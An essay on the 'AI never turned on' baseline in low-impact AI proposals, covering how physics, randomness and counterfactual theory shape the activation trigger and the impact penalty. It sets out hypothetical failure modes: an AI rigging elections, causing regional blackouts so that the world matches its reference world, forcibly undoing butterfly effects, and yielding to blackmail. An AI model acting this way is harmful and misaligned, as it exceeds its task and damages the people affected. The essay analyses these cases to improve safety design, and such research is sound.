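# How the "AI was never turned on" counterfactual depends on determinism, many-worlds and the source of randomness

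## The world in which the AI was never turned on

In AI safety research, proposals for low-impact AI give a system an ordinary goal and add a penalty for changing the world in ways the goal did not call for. The penalty needs a baseline from which to measure change, and several proposals use the world as it would have been if the system had stayed off. If all goes well, this reference world never exists, so the designers have to define it. One way is to send the "on" signal through a physical event that could have stopped it, and to define the reference world as the one in which the signal was stopped.

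That event makes the design depend on physics. An AI might conclude that nothing could have stopped the signal, or that something did stop it in another branch of reality. Its penalty would then depend on a comparison that its designers may never have considered.

### Why measure from an AI that stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with three tasks: make paperclips, filter the spam in one account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak system would do these roughly as intended. A very powerful one could meet the same goals by seizing the Earth's resources to make paperclips, shutting down the internet, or killing the patient along with the tumour. The usual fix is to list what the system must not do, but the list has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein, then researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford,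 wanted instead to have the AI make very little difference to the world overall, which would rule out most of the disasters without anyone having to name them.

In *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design*, Armstrong described his designs as attempts to replace problems like "define human happiness" with problems like "define counterfactuals", which he thought should be easier. He also listed the parts that such designs tend to leave underdefined, including how to define a physical event effectively.

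The world in which the AI stayed off is a natural baseline because an AI that never ran presumably had very little impact. But the AI could have stayed off for many reasons. The laboratory might have burned down, gone bankrupt, or cancelled the project after a frightening test. An AI that compared the real world with the most likely of these alternatives could end up treating a laboratory fire as part of the normal course of events. The designers want a world that matches the real one up to the moment of activation and departs from it at one tiny point.

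A second difficulty is that a running AI knows it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use a prior probability distribution, which can be read as the probabilities that held before the AI accounted for its own activation.

### The wire, the gas and the penalty

The activation signal travels along a wire through a noisy environment that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using an unstable gas. If the signal gets through, the AI starts (event X); if the gas blocks it, the AI stays off (¬X). The wire and the gas together form the activation trigger.

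The AI then takes its probability distribution P over possible worlds and conditions on each event. Conditioning means keeping only the cases in which the event happened and rescaling their probabilities so that they add up to 1. P(·|X) describes how the world goes with the AI on. P(·|¬X) describes how it goes with the AI off, and this second distribution is the reference world. (Armstrong and Levinstein remark in a footnote that a causal notion of "what if" might serve better, and keep to conditioning for simplicity.)

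They want P(X) close to 1. Having built the AI, its designers would like to use it, and the rarity of ¬X does no harm to the comparison. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and the probability that it blocks the signal *and* Alice wins the next election is 0.0000005. Then P(Alice wins|¬X) is 0.0000005 divided by 0.000001, or 0.5. If the gas blocked one signal in ten, the sum would be 0.05 divided by 0.1, which is again 0.5. So the designers can make failure as rare as they like, provided they do not make it impossible. At zero the sum becomes 0 divided by 0 and the reference world has no definition. (People with a dead machine on their hands would probably just try again, a complication that Armstrong and Levinstein leave to other work.)

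The AI's score is

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the ordinary goal, R is the impact penalty, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u and make performance near that bound fairly easy to reach. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous R in return for an even more enormous u.

That leaves R. A direct comparison of worlds fails at once, because every world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero on one side or the other. It also fails for a more basic reason: any difference at all, including the difference between X and ¬X, rearranges particles, and the rearrangement spreads. Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is coarse-graining. They choose a very long list of large-scale variables (air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions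 or billions more) and treat two worlds as the same if they agree on the whole list. Writing V for the values of the listed variables, the penalty is the largest gap in probability that the AI's being on opens up anywhere:

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

The list must exclude variables that differ between X and ¬X whatever the AI does. The AI's own electricity consumption is one example, and including it would penalize the AI for merely existing. The whole county's electricity consumption can be included if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

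Suppose the only variable is the winner of an election between Alice and Bob, and Alice's probability of winning is 0.50 in the reference world. Let μ be 10 and let u be at most 1. The AI has a plan that would give u = 0.9 and, as a side effect, raise Alice's probability to 0.52. R is then 0.02, the penalty is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the plan scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Doing nothing scores about 0, so the AI goes ahead. A second plan would give the full u of 1 by rigging the election, which raises Alice's probability from 0.50 to 1. R is then 0.5, the penalty is 5, and the plan scores −4. A plan with u = 1 breaks even if it shifts the probability by 0.1, because the penalty is then also 1.

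These probabilities are judged in advance, and Armstrong and Levinstein use an election to show why that matters. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and tips a very close race. The breakfast changed who governs, but nobody, including the AI, could have foreseen that, so the probabilities with and without the AI are nearly the same and the penalty is close to zero. That seems right, since many other small things could have swung a race that close.

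The formula can give a much smaller penalty when there are more variables, which the one-variable example doesn't show. V stands for the whole list at once, so each added variable divides the worlds into more and smaller cells. If ten more yes-or-no variables are added beside the election, each independent and evenly balanced, there are 2,048 cells with a probability of about 0.0005 each. Rigging the election doubles the probability of half the cells and reduces the rest to zero, so no cell's probability changes by more than about 0.0005, and the penalty falls from 5 to 0.005. Taking the maximum over cells therefore catches an AI that forces the world into one predictable state, but it can miss an AI that takes control of a single variable and leaves the others alone. Adding up the gaps over all the cells avoids this (the total is 1 with or without the ten extra variables), as does comparing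 the variables one at a time, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their maximum.

Choosing μ is hard. R is a difference between two probabilities here, so it can never exceed 1, and only μ can make the penalty large enough to deter the AI. With μ = 1, the penalty for rigging an election is 0.5, which a u of 1 outweighs. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think it is especially safe to start with a huge μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. A designer might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

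They offer several other definitions of R. One measures how much learning X changes the expected value of many different utility functions (rules that score outcomes). Another measures how much of the future an ideal observer would have to examine to find evidence of about ten to one for or against the AI having run. All of them compare X with ¬X, so choosing a different penalty doesn't help a designer who is unhappy with the trigger.

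### The 2012 version

An earlier paper, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), already contains the device. It describes a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple", which would then act in the world. The code passes along a wire, where a random event X either leaves it intact (X = 1, very likely) or erases it (X = 0). The question "What if the disciple had never existed?" then becomes "What if X = 0?", which concerns one small event that the designers built themselves.

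Armstrong recognized that this has a drawback: "the AI needs a good ontology, it needs to locate X in the world". An ontology here is the AI's account of what kinds of thing exist. He called these problems much simpler than those facing other approaches to counterfactuals. That is plausible if the AI's ontology stays fixed, but much less clear if the AI is good enough at physics to replace it.

The comments under the post anticipate much of the later debate. One reader predicted that an AI with a penalty of this kind would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel every butterfly effect and return the world to its reference course. Another replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if u lies between 0 and 1, doing nothing is better for it than any scheme with a penalty above 1. As for butterfly effects, suppose that a hurricane occurs exactly when an odd number of a million small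 events happen, and that one of those events is a fair coin toss. Changing any of the others leaves the probability of the hurricane at one half. The reply works for effects that nobody can foresee, but it does not cover a third commenter's case, in which the AI answers a mathematical question, the answer proves a theorem, and the AI can foresee that the theorem will lead to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer might reveal just as much, so the AI again has an incentive to undo the effect by force.

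In the same thread, the defender of the scheme proposed a switch controlled by a quantum measurement. The critic doubted that anyone had found a safety trick "that works in quantum universes but not classical ones". The defender replied that he did not mind whether the randomness was real or only in the AI's mind, and said that explicit randomness just makes it easy to define the worlds in which the event goes each way. He was also sceptical that anyone could define the event *for an AI*.

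### The physics behind "could have been blocked"

Whether the gas could really have stopped the signal depends on what physics is like underneath, and there are several live accounts of that.

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. In many physical theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, the present state fixes the past as well as the future. Even what happens in a single room a month from now is fixed only by the state of everything within a light-month of it, because light from anywhere in that sphere could arrive in time to make a difference. Determinism does not imply predictability, since no agent inside the world could compute its whole future, and chaos can prevent prediction of even a small part of it. A deterministic gas could therefore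 look like pure noise to everyone involved, even though the positions and speeds of its molecules had already determined whether the signal would pass.

A chance is a physical probability that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, while a credence measures how strongly an agent believes something. If somebody tosses a coin and covers it, the result is settled, but an onlooker's credence in heads is still one half. The standard link between the two is David Lewis's Principal Principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* summarises it, people who know the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should adopt that number as their credence. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, try to derive this norm without circularity. Some philosophers think that chances can exist even under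 deterministic laws. Gallow, for example, defends an account on which a spun roulette wheel would still have a chance of about one half of stopping on black. In the impact penalty, P is a credence, because Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI calculate R with its own probability estimator. The physical chance that the gas blocks the signal therefore affects the penalty only through what the AI believes about it.

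The main reason to think that the world contains basic chances is quantum mechanics. The theory describes an unobserved system by a wavefunction, which gives each possible outcome a number called an amplitude and changes smoothly under Schrödinger's equation. Squaring the size of the amplitude gives the probability, so an amplitude of 0.001 for "blocked" means one chance in a million. But anyone who looks finds a single outcome. On collapse views, the wavefunction really collapses to that outcome, at random. The widely taught Copenhagen interpretation usually ties collapse to measurement, without saying precisely what counts as a measurement. Spontaneous-collapse theories, which date from the late 1980s, alter Schrödinger's equation so that the wavefunction occasionally collapses by itself. If something like this is right, a trigger driven by a quantum event has one outcome, and nothing beforehand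 determined which.

Many-worlds, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, has no collapse. The wavefunction divides into branches, and every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch. If a quantum trigger determines whether X happens, X happens in one branch and ¬X in another. With the amplitude above, the blocked branch has a branch weight (its squared amplitude) of one in a million. Many-worlds theorists use these weights as probabilities, but whether this is justified has long been disputed, since both outcomes occur whatever the weights are.

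Hidden-variable theories restore a single outcome and, in their best-known form, determinism. A hidden variable is an unobserved physical quantity that would fix an outcome that looks random. In the theory that Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles always have definite positions and a "pilot wave" guides them, but no observer can ever know the full state. Experiments that grew out of John Bell's work in the 1960s have ruled out theories in which particles both have definite properties before anyone measures them and respond only to their immediate surroundings. Bohm's theory keeps the definite properties and accepts instantaneous influence at a distance. On this view, a hidden fact had already settled whether the gas would block the signal.

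Physicists disagree about which of these accounts is correct. For the centenary of quantum mechanics, *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, and also invited attendees of an anniversary meeting to respond. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reported the 1,101 answers. Copenhagen led with 36%, followed by epistemic approaches, on which quantum states represent only information, with 17%, many-worlds with 15%, pilot-wave theory with 7% and spontaneous collapse with 4%. (*Nature* later acknowledged that it had wrongly grouped many-worlds with a different view, consistent histories, so the 15% does not measure support for many-worlds alone.) Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct; the others rated it adequate or useful. Copenhagen also led a larger survey by the American Physical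 Society's *Physics Magazine*. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reported 35.7% for Copenhagen and 11% for many-worlds, which came behind both "no opinion" and "other". Neither survey drew a random sample, and a majority vote would not establish which interpretation is correct. But the figures make it hard to justify a safety design that works under only one interpretation.

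In Gibney's report, three-quarters of respondents also expected a more complete theory to supersede quantum mechanics, though most of them thought that parts of it would survive. This may matter more for an AI than the split itself, because an AI that does physics well might find that theory and would then have to work out how the new theory describes its old trigger.

### What a usable trigger has to provide

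Neither the 2012 post nor the 2015 paper gives a specification for the trigger. The list below is an analysis of what the two proposals need in order to work.

1. ¬X must have a non-zero probability. Armstrong and Levinstein assume this openly. Since the AI computes the penalty, the probability that counts is the one in the AI's own distribution P, before it takes account of the fact that it is running. A gas with a genuine chance of blocking the signal is no help if the AI has come to assign that outcome a probability of exactly zero.

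2. ¬X must bring no other difference with it, apart from the AI's being off and whatever follows from that. If the only thing that ever stops the signal is a regional power cut, the reference world is a world with a power cut, and an AI that wants to resemble it has a reason to turn out the lights. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with a neighbouring problem when they put the AI in a sealed box. The box is there to stop people from seeing whether the AI is on, so that it can affect the world only through its decisions and not through the bare fact that it exists. The box does nothing about causes further back that the trigger shares with the rest of the world.

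3. The AI must still be able to identify X after its physics changes. The designers will have described the trigger in terms of wires, gases and signals. A later theory may have no such items among its basic objects, or may contain several things that fit the description equally well. Armstrong and Levinstein see the same danger in another part of the design: they want an abstract definition of the AI's probability estimator, because anyone can tamper with "that box over there". The trigger is harder to treat that way, since it has to be a particular event in a particular place.

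## Whether the trigger must be truly random or only independent

The gas that might stop the activation signal is random in the everyday sense, which conflates three properties. An outcome is *undetermined* if the earlier state of the world and the laws of physics did not fix it. It is *unpredictable* to the AI if the AI cannot work it out beforehand. It is *independent* if learning it would reveal nothing about the rest of the world except the outcome's own effects.

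The penalty formula does not depend on whether the outcome was determined. It requires only that the AI be slightly less than certain of X. Independence matters more, because if a blocked signal is also evidence of something else, such as the regional power cut, that becomes part of the reference world too.

### Four candidate devices

A coin toss obeys Newtonian mechanics, so how the coin leaves the thumb determines the outcome, but people can't predict it because tiny differences in the launch change the result. The outcome is also not quite independent of its surroundings. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses, of which 50.8% landed on the side that started face up. A physical model from 2007 had predicted about 51%, because a wobbling coin spends slightly more of its flight with that side up. Heads and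 tails came up equally often overall, but the same-side bias varied between people, and one participant's coin landed on its starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses.

This same-side bias hardly matters for a single toss. But a trigger has to make one outcome much rarer than the other, so its designers might keep the AI off only if twenty tosses in a row come up heads, which has about a one in a million chance. Suppose that the first toss starts heads up and each later one starts from the side on which the last one landed, as in the protocol of Bartoš and colleagues. Someone whose coins land on their starting side 60.1% of the time would then produce the full run about 40 times as often as someone with no bias. If the AI had thought the two equally likely to do the tossing, a blocked signal would make it about 97.5% sure that the biased person did it. The same arithmetic applies to more important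 causes, and a rarer event can be stronger evidence for a cause that makes it more likely.

Thermal noise comes from the motion of very many particles, which is deterministic in classical physics. Frauchiger, Renner and Troyer (2013), in *True randomness from realistic quantum devices*, point out that such noise then counts as provably random only if the microscopic details are inaccessible. They think this assumption is usually hard to justify. Resistors and Zener diodes, which engineers use as noise sources, have memory effects, so someone who knew the device's state could predict its behaviour. Changes in the supply voltage or incoming radiation can also influence it.

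A pseudorandom generator applies a fixed function to a short starting number, the seed. The seed determines the entire output, although people who don't know the seed may be unable to tell that output from truly random numbers. Frauchiger and colleagues imagine two generators that output the same stored string of bits. Both are likely to pass any statistical test for evenness, yet anyone with access to one can predict the other. If one controlled the trigger and the other picked the winning numbers in a national lottery, a blocked signal would be evidence about those numbers.

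Their example of a quantum measurement is a single photon that meets a beam splitter and goes to one of two detectors, each with probability one half. In the ideal case, nobody could have predicted which detector it would reach. Real light sources sometimes emit several photons at once, and real detectors sometimes miss them. If photons reach both detectors and only one is sensitive at that moment, the device outputs detector noise, which may depend on its history and environment.

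| Device | Undetermined? | Unpredictable to the AI? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum measurement | Yes on collapse views, no on pilot-wave theory; on many-worlds both outcomes occur | Yes, if the device is close to ideal | Yes, if the device is close to ideal |
| Coin toss | No in Newtonian mechanics | Mostly | Mostly, apart from the starting side and the tosser |
| Thermal noise | No in classical physics | Yes, unless the AI can learn the microscopic state | Only if voltage, radiation and similar influences are under control |
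| Pseudorandom number | No, once the seed is in place | Only without the seed | Only if nothing else shares the seed |

### The quantum switch of 2012

Whether the randomness has to be real came up in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where one commenter proposed a quantum switch. In this design, the AI sits in a well-insulated box, and all of its actions pass through a switch that a yes-or-no quantum measurement controls. The actions take effect on only one of the two outcomes. The AI receives a penalty for the distance between the two resulting worlds, judged outside the box and over the next hour. After thirty minutes somebody shreds everything in the box except one register, then takes the register out at the end of the hour and reads the answer.

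The critic distrusted a trick that seemed to need quantum mechanics, and asked to assume a classical universe and discuss only the probabilities in the AI's beliefs. The proposer didn't object, having used quantum coins only to make the idea clearer. A third participant agreed with the critic that quantum uncertainty and ordinary ignorance can be treated alike, at least for an agent without unusual preferences about quantum configurations.

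The formula as it stands does not require true randomness. P is a credence, so the sums come out the same whether a probability of one in a million reflects physics or ignorance. But not every kind of ignorance will do. An AI that simply didn't know whether its designers went ahead would also be uncertain about X, but its reference world would include the bankruptcies and laboratory fires that might have stopped them. An explicit random event excludes these, so it does more than make the definition clearer.

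Another comment under the post warned that an agent of this design would be open to blackmail by anyone who knew the value of X, or who could persuade the agent that they might. The comment gave no mechanism, but an outsider who can find out whether the signal got through could threaten to wreck the stock exchange if it did, and to leave it alone if it did not. Unless the AI gave in, the damage would count towards its penalty. Better randomness would not prevent this, because the outsider learns the outcome after the event. Hiding the AI's activity from people, which is the purpose of the sealed box in the 2015 paper, would help more.

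### A power surge in the reference world

Suppose that a power surge hits the laboratory's district at the time of activation with probability 0.01. A surge disturbs the gas enough to block the signal half the time. Without a surge, the gas blocks one signal in 10,000. Then

P(¬X) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.005099

P(surge|¬X) = 0.005 / 0.005099 ≈ 0.98

P(surge|X) = 0.005 / 0.994901 ≈ 0.005

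The designers wanted the reference world to be an ordinary day on which the AI happened to stay off, but it nearly always contains a surge.

Suppose every surge blacks out the district for the rest of the day, and the blackout is the only variable on the list. As in the election example, μ is 10 and u is at most 1. If the AI leaves the grid alone, R is about 0.98 − 0.005, so the penalty is nearly 10. The AI incurs this penalty even if it does nothing, so the usual reassurance that a low-impact AI can always choose inaction no longer applies. If it instead cuts off the district's power in about 98% of the cases in which it runs, R falls to roughly zero and it can get the full reward for its task, so the penalty gives it a reason to cause blackouts.

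Making the gas more reliable would make this worse. If the gas blocked one signal in ten when there was no surge, surges would cause only about 5% of the blocked signals, but if it blocked one in a million, they would cause 99.98%. This is a drawback of the P(X) close to 1 that Armstrong and Levinstein want, because making the harmless causes of failure rarer means that the harmful ones account for a larger share of failures.

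### Conditioning and intervention

The trouble comes from treating the blocked signal as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives a standard example of the same pattern, taken from Jeffrey. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. Seeing the mercury fall is a reason to expect a storm, but lowering it by hand is not.

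Lowering it by hand is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, the do-operator, which works on a causal model, meaning a set of rules that state how each variable depends on its causes. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, do(X = x) replaces the rule for X with a constant, which cuts X off from its causes. The other rules stay as they were. In the surge example, writing do(¬X) for setting the signal to "blocked",

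P(V|do(¬X)) = 0.01 × P(V|¬X, surge) + 0.99 × P(V|¬X, no surge)

The surge has its ordinary probability of 0.01 both with and without do(X). If the AI leaves the grid alone, the chance of a blackout is 0.01 in both worlds and R is zero, as the designers wanted.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of an extreme case, in which a common cause drives two variables that have no direct link. Setting the first variable to 1 leaves the second at its ordinary probability p, while conditioning on the first being 1 makes the second certain. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) states that the two operations give different results whenever there are common causes that nobody has observed or controlled for. An independent trigger has no such causes, so a designer can use either operation.

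Armstrong and Levinstein allow in a footnote that a causal "what if" may suit anyone who is "especially interested in, say, X's expected causal consequences and not in its evidential impact". That seems to describe anyone who wants a low-impact AI, since the penalty is meant to limit what the AI causes, and the AI can't cause a surge that struck before it started. So the case for intervention looks strong.

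However, intervention needs a causal model, which can be wrong, whereas conditioning needs only probabilities. If the AI mistakenly believed that a blocked signal *causes* surges, P(surge|do(¬X)) would be 0.98 again and the incentive to cause blackouts would return. *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response and Dynamic cavity* (2015) describes the general question of when data gathered before an intervention are enough to determine its effects. One can answer it with Pearl's rules even if some variables are unobserved, but only if one already knows which variables influence which.

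The designers could gather some of the data themselves. They could send millions of signals through the gas with no AI at the other end and check whether the blocked ones coincide with surges, storms or anything else on record. This would detect a link as strong as the one above, but not a link to something they never thought to record, so it would be prudent to use both a well-isolated trigger and the causal definition.

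### What a quantum trigger adds

A quantum measurement gives a physical reason to expect independence, which passing tests cannot provide. Frauchiger and colleagues call an outcome truly random if it is evenly distributed and uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from the event could reach without travelling faster than light. A trigger does not need to be evenly distributed, but the second condition is close to what the reference world requires, which is that the outcome has no links to earlier causes or distant events and that its consequences can differ.

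This follows from quantum theory under two assumptions about the device. The system must be in a pure state before the measurement, so that no fact about its preparation remains unknown, and the measurement must be projective, which roughly means ideally sharp. Frauchiger and colleagues also cite a result that extends the guarantee to any theory that agrees with the predictions of quantum mechanics and allows true randomness in principle. The last condition matters because it excludes theories in which everything, including the experimenters' choices, was settled from the start.

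Acín and Masanes (2017), in *Certified randomness in quantum physics*, consider assumptions about the inner workings of devices hard to meet in practice. They review device-independent methods, which need no model of the device and use correlations between measurements as evidence, as in Bell experiments. The method in *Quantum Randomness Generation by Probability Estimation with Classical Side Information* (2017) still requires devices that obey physical limits on communication, such as the speed of light. Pivoluska and Plesch (2015), in *Device Independent Random Number Generation*, write that the protocols also need at least a weak source of randomness to start, because without any, "even a quantum world would have a fully deterministic description".

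The size of the permitted error also matters more for a trigger than it might for other uses. In an early device-independent demonstration, the claimed entropy was 42 bits, with an error of 0.01. If a signal is blocked with probability one in a million, that error is ten thousand times larger than the probability of blocking, so the guarantee could hold even if every blocked signal had an outside cause. In general, if the joint distribution of the trigger and its surroundings is within ε of the ideal, the probability of an outside event given ¬X can be off by about ε/P(¬X).

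This is cheap to fix for a device that its makers understand. Frauchiger and colleagues pass the raw output through a hash function, which compresses it into fewer and better bits. Their formula implies that 20 bits with an ε of one in a hundred million need raw output with about 73 bits of min-entropy, a measure of how hard the output is to guess for someone who knows everything about its surroundings. The designers could then keep the AI off only if all 20 bits are zero, again about one chance in a million, and the probabilities in the reference world would be off by at most about 0.01. Another 20 bits of raw min-entropy would bring that down to about 0.00001. (The hash function itself has to be chosen at random and independently, so this method too needs some randomness to start from.)

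Even a perfect quantum measurement can be part of an ordinary circuit that fails for other reasons. Suppose the measurement blocks one signal in a million and the laboratory's power fails during activation once in 10,000 times. If ¬X means "the AI did not start", power failures account for 99% of the cases, and the surge problem returns. Defining both X and ¬X by a recorded result of the measurement solves this, because days on which the power failed before the measurement then count as neither. A missing detection should not count as "blocked" either, because a broken detector also detects nothing.

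### Whether coins and gases are quantum already

Quantum and everyday triggers may differ less than this suggests. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that every successful practical use of probability originates in quantum fluctuations, which ordinary processes amplify until they matter at human scales.

Albrecht and Phillips's main calculation treats a substance as a collection of colliding balls. Quantum mechanics makes each ball's position and momentum slightly uncertain, so how squarely two balls will meet is also uncertain, and each collision multiplies that uncertainty. They count the collisions needed before the uncertainty is as large as a ball's radius, at which point physics no longer determines which ball hits which. They get 25 collisions for bumper cars and 8 for billiards. For water and air the result is below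 1, which means the formula breaks down because quantum uncertainty dominates from the outset.

For coins, they trace the uncertainty to the timing of nerve signals, which varies by about a millisecond. They attribute this variation to the jostling of molecules in water, which by their first calculation is a quantum effect. With a hand moving at 5 metres per second, a flip that adds another 5, and a coin one centimetre across, a millisecond's difference changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to exchange heads and tails. They admit that they have surely neglected significant factors. Their coin is also unusually small. For a one-euro coin, which is more than twice as wide, the same formula gives an uncertainty of about a fifth of a turn. That is still a large quantum contribution, but it's no longer obvious that it outweighs everything else.

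The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a counterexample: people can bet on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event influences. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the bet is fair only if whoever picked the digit did so without regard to its value, and that quantum noise, in the person's nerves or in a roulette wheel, ensures this. Quantum noise may not always be the source, but even on their account, the bet is fair because the choice of digit is independent of its value.

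If they are right, Armstrong and Levinstein's gas was already a quantum trigger, and the critic's contrast between quantum and classical universes hardly applies to real hardware. At least on interpretations of quantum mechanics that allow outcomes not fixed by earlier physics, the designers could get one without a beam splitter. They would still need to isolate the gas. The surge may also have a quantum origin, in a fluctuation that grew into a lightning strike, but P(surge|¬X) is still 0.98. Within a collision or so, an individual molecule's motion no longer reflects its past, but the gas's temperature and pressure, and the voltage across it, still do, and any of these could affect how often the gas blocks the signal. A quantum origin also does not guarantee even odds. A coin could land on its starting side 50.8% of the time even if all its remaining uncertainty came from quantum mechanics.

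Albrecht and Phillips also limit their claim to the probabilities that a theory assigns to data. They exclude a scientist's confidence in the theory itself, which they treat as a personal state of mind. The AI's P has to combine the two, because an AI that is unsure which physics is correct will be unsure what its trigger could have done.

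## The reference world if physics is deterministic

An AI that studies physics might conclude that the world is deterministic. If so, the gas molecules were always going to be where they were, and the signal was always going to get through. The AI might then infer that "the world in which the AI was never turned on" describes nothing.

### The argument that nothing could have stopped the signal

Write H for the complete state of the world at some moment long before activation, and L for the laws of nature. The argument then runs:

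1. H and L together entail everything that happens later, including X.
2. By the time of activation, nobody could have made H or L different.
3. Whatever follows from H and L was therefore unavoidable, so ¬X was impossible.
4. An impossible event has no consequences, so P(V|¬X) describes nothing and the AI has nothing to compare its own world with.

The first premise is just determinism, and the second is hard to dispute. The problem is the word "impossible". ¬X contradicts H and L together, but it is consistent both in itself and with L alone, since the same laws would have produced ¬X from a slightly different starting state. So ¬X may have consequences, provided the person asking about them is willing to give up H or L.

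Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, studies a more careful version, about someone who did not blink at a certain moment. It seems that if she had blinked, the distant past would have been the same, the laws would still have been true, and so would anything the two together entail. Given determinism, they entail every truth, including that she did not blink. So if she had blinked, she would not have blinked, and since a contradiction entails everything, anything at all would have been true. The same argument about a blocked signal instead of a blink makes every statement about the reference world true.

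Dorr thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong. People can easily work out which domino would ring a bell if it fell, and they reason in much the same way whether or not they think the dominoes are deterministic. So we have to reject one of the assumptions, and the serious candidates are the unchanged past and the unchanged laws.

The penalty can start from something weaker, because P is a credence. Suppose the AI knows the laws but not the starting condition, and thinks ten million possibilities are equally likely. Under the laws, ten of them lead to a blocked signal, and Alice wins the election in five of those ten. P(¬X) is then ten in ten million, or one in a million, and P(Alice wins|¬X) is 5/10, or 0.5. A truly random gas would give the same figures. Only one starting condition is real, and it almost certainly leads to X, but the calculation doesn't use that fact.

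Armstrong never relied on anything stronger. His 2013 post *Reduced impact AI* assumes classical mechanics (in the form of general relativity) throughout, and the trigger might be an electron travelling down a slightly noisy wire. The post defines "the AI never existed" as "¬X and B", where B is background knowledge about the world before activation, and calls ¬X "a perfectly acceptable physical situation". In a deterministic world this is right as long as B leaves out enough of H. If B gave the position and speed of every particle near the wire, "¬X and B" would contradict the laws of physics.

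So the argument leaves the reference world intact, but shows that it depends on what the AI doesn't know, which a powerful AI may learn.

### How much of the past would have to differ

If the signal had been blocked in a deterministic world, something else would have been different too. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) state in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* that either something violated the laws or the background conditions were different. They add that this choice arises for any deterministic *model*, even if the world is indeterministic at the quantum level. An AI that models its laboratory classically therefore has to choose between the two options, whatever the true physics is.

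Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives up the laws. On his definition, two worlds that both obey the same deterministic laws are either exactly alike for all of time or not exactly alike during any stretch of it. His example is a nuclear button that President Nixon never pressed. Lewis considers four kinds of world in which Nixon does press it:

- The world matches the real one exactly until just before the press. Then a "tiny miracle" occurs (perhaps a few extra neurons fire), Nixon presses the button, and the missiles fly.
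- No miracle occurs, so the world differs from the real one throughout its history.
- A second tiny miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint stays on the button and the click stays on tape.
- A vast miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace, down to the light that left through the window.

People who say that there would have been a war if Nixon had pressed the button have the first kind of world in mind, and Lewis looks for a measure of similarity that makes that kind the closest to ours. His measure gives the most weight to avoiding large and widespread violations of law, then to exactly matching as much of our world as possible, then to avoiding even small violations. It gives little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

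For the trigger, this gives a reference world that is identical to the real one until just before the signal reaches the gas. A few molecules then swerve in a way that the actual laws forbid, the signal stops, and the laws hold from then on. This is almost exactly what the designers wanted. It also matters that Lewis gives little weight to approximate resemblance, because a world in which the gas blocks the signal and a second small miracle starts the AI anyway would look much more like the real one for decades. If that were the reference world, R would be close to zero whatever the AI did.

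It is doubtful that Lewis's ranking always picks the right world. He wanted it to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues from the physics of irreversible processes that it fails to do so in many ordinary cases. A designer can avoid the problem by stipulating a simpler rule, which Lewis himself describes: keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before the event, change no more than necessary to bring the event about, and let the laws run afterwards. Lewis was dissatisfied with this rule as a general theory because it can't handle "If kangaroos had no tails", which concerns no particular time, and because it rules out time travel by definition, but neither defect matters much for a gas and a wire.

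Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. On this view, if the signal had been blocked, history would have been different all the way back, though only very slightly until shortly before activation. Lewis had doubted that such worlds exist, since small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in the best deterministic theories the later state depends continuously on the earlier one, so a world that starts close enough to the real one can stay as close as we like over any finite stretch of history. Dorr adds that the rapid growth of small differences helps, because worlds that are almost indistinguishable up to activation can then diverge widely within a second.

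One of Dorr's examples, which suits the trigger well, is a seminar room with its air spread out evenly. Dorr argues that some lawful worlds approximately match the real one up to now, but in the next moment all the air molecules in the room gather in one corner. His argument relies on what he calls the Independence Conjecture, that the large-scale future is approximately independent of the large-scale past once the present large-scale state (temperatures, pressures, densities) is given. Nobody has proved it, but it underlies many successful equations in statistical mechanics. If air can gather in a corner without a noticeably different past, a gas can surely block one signal without one too.

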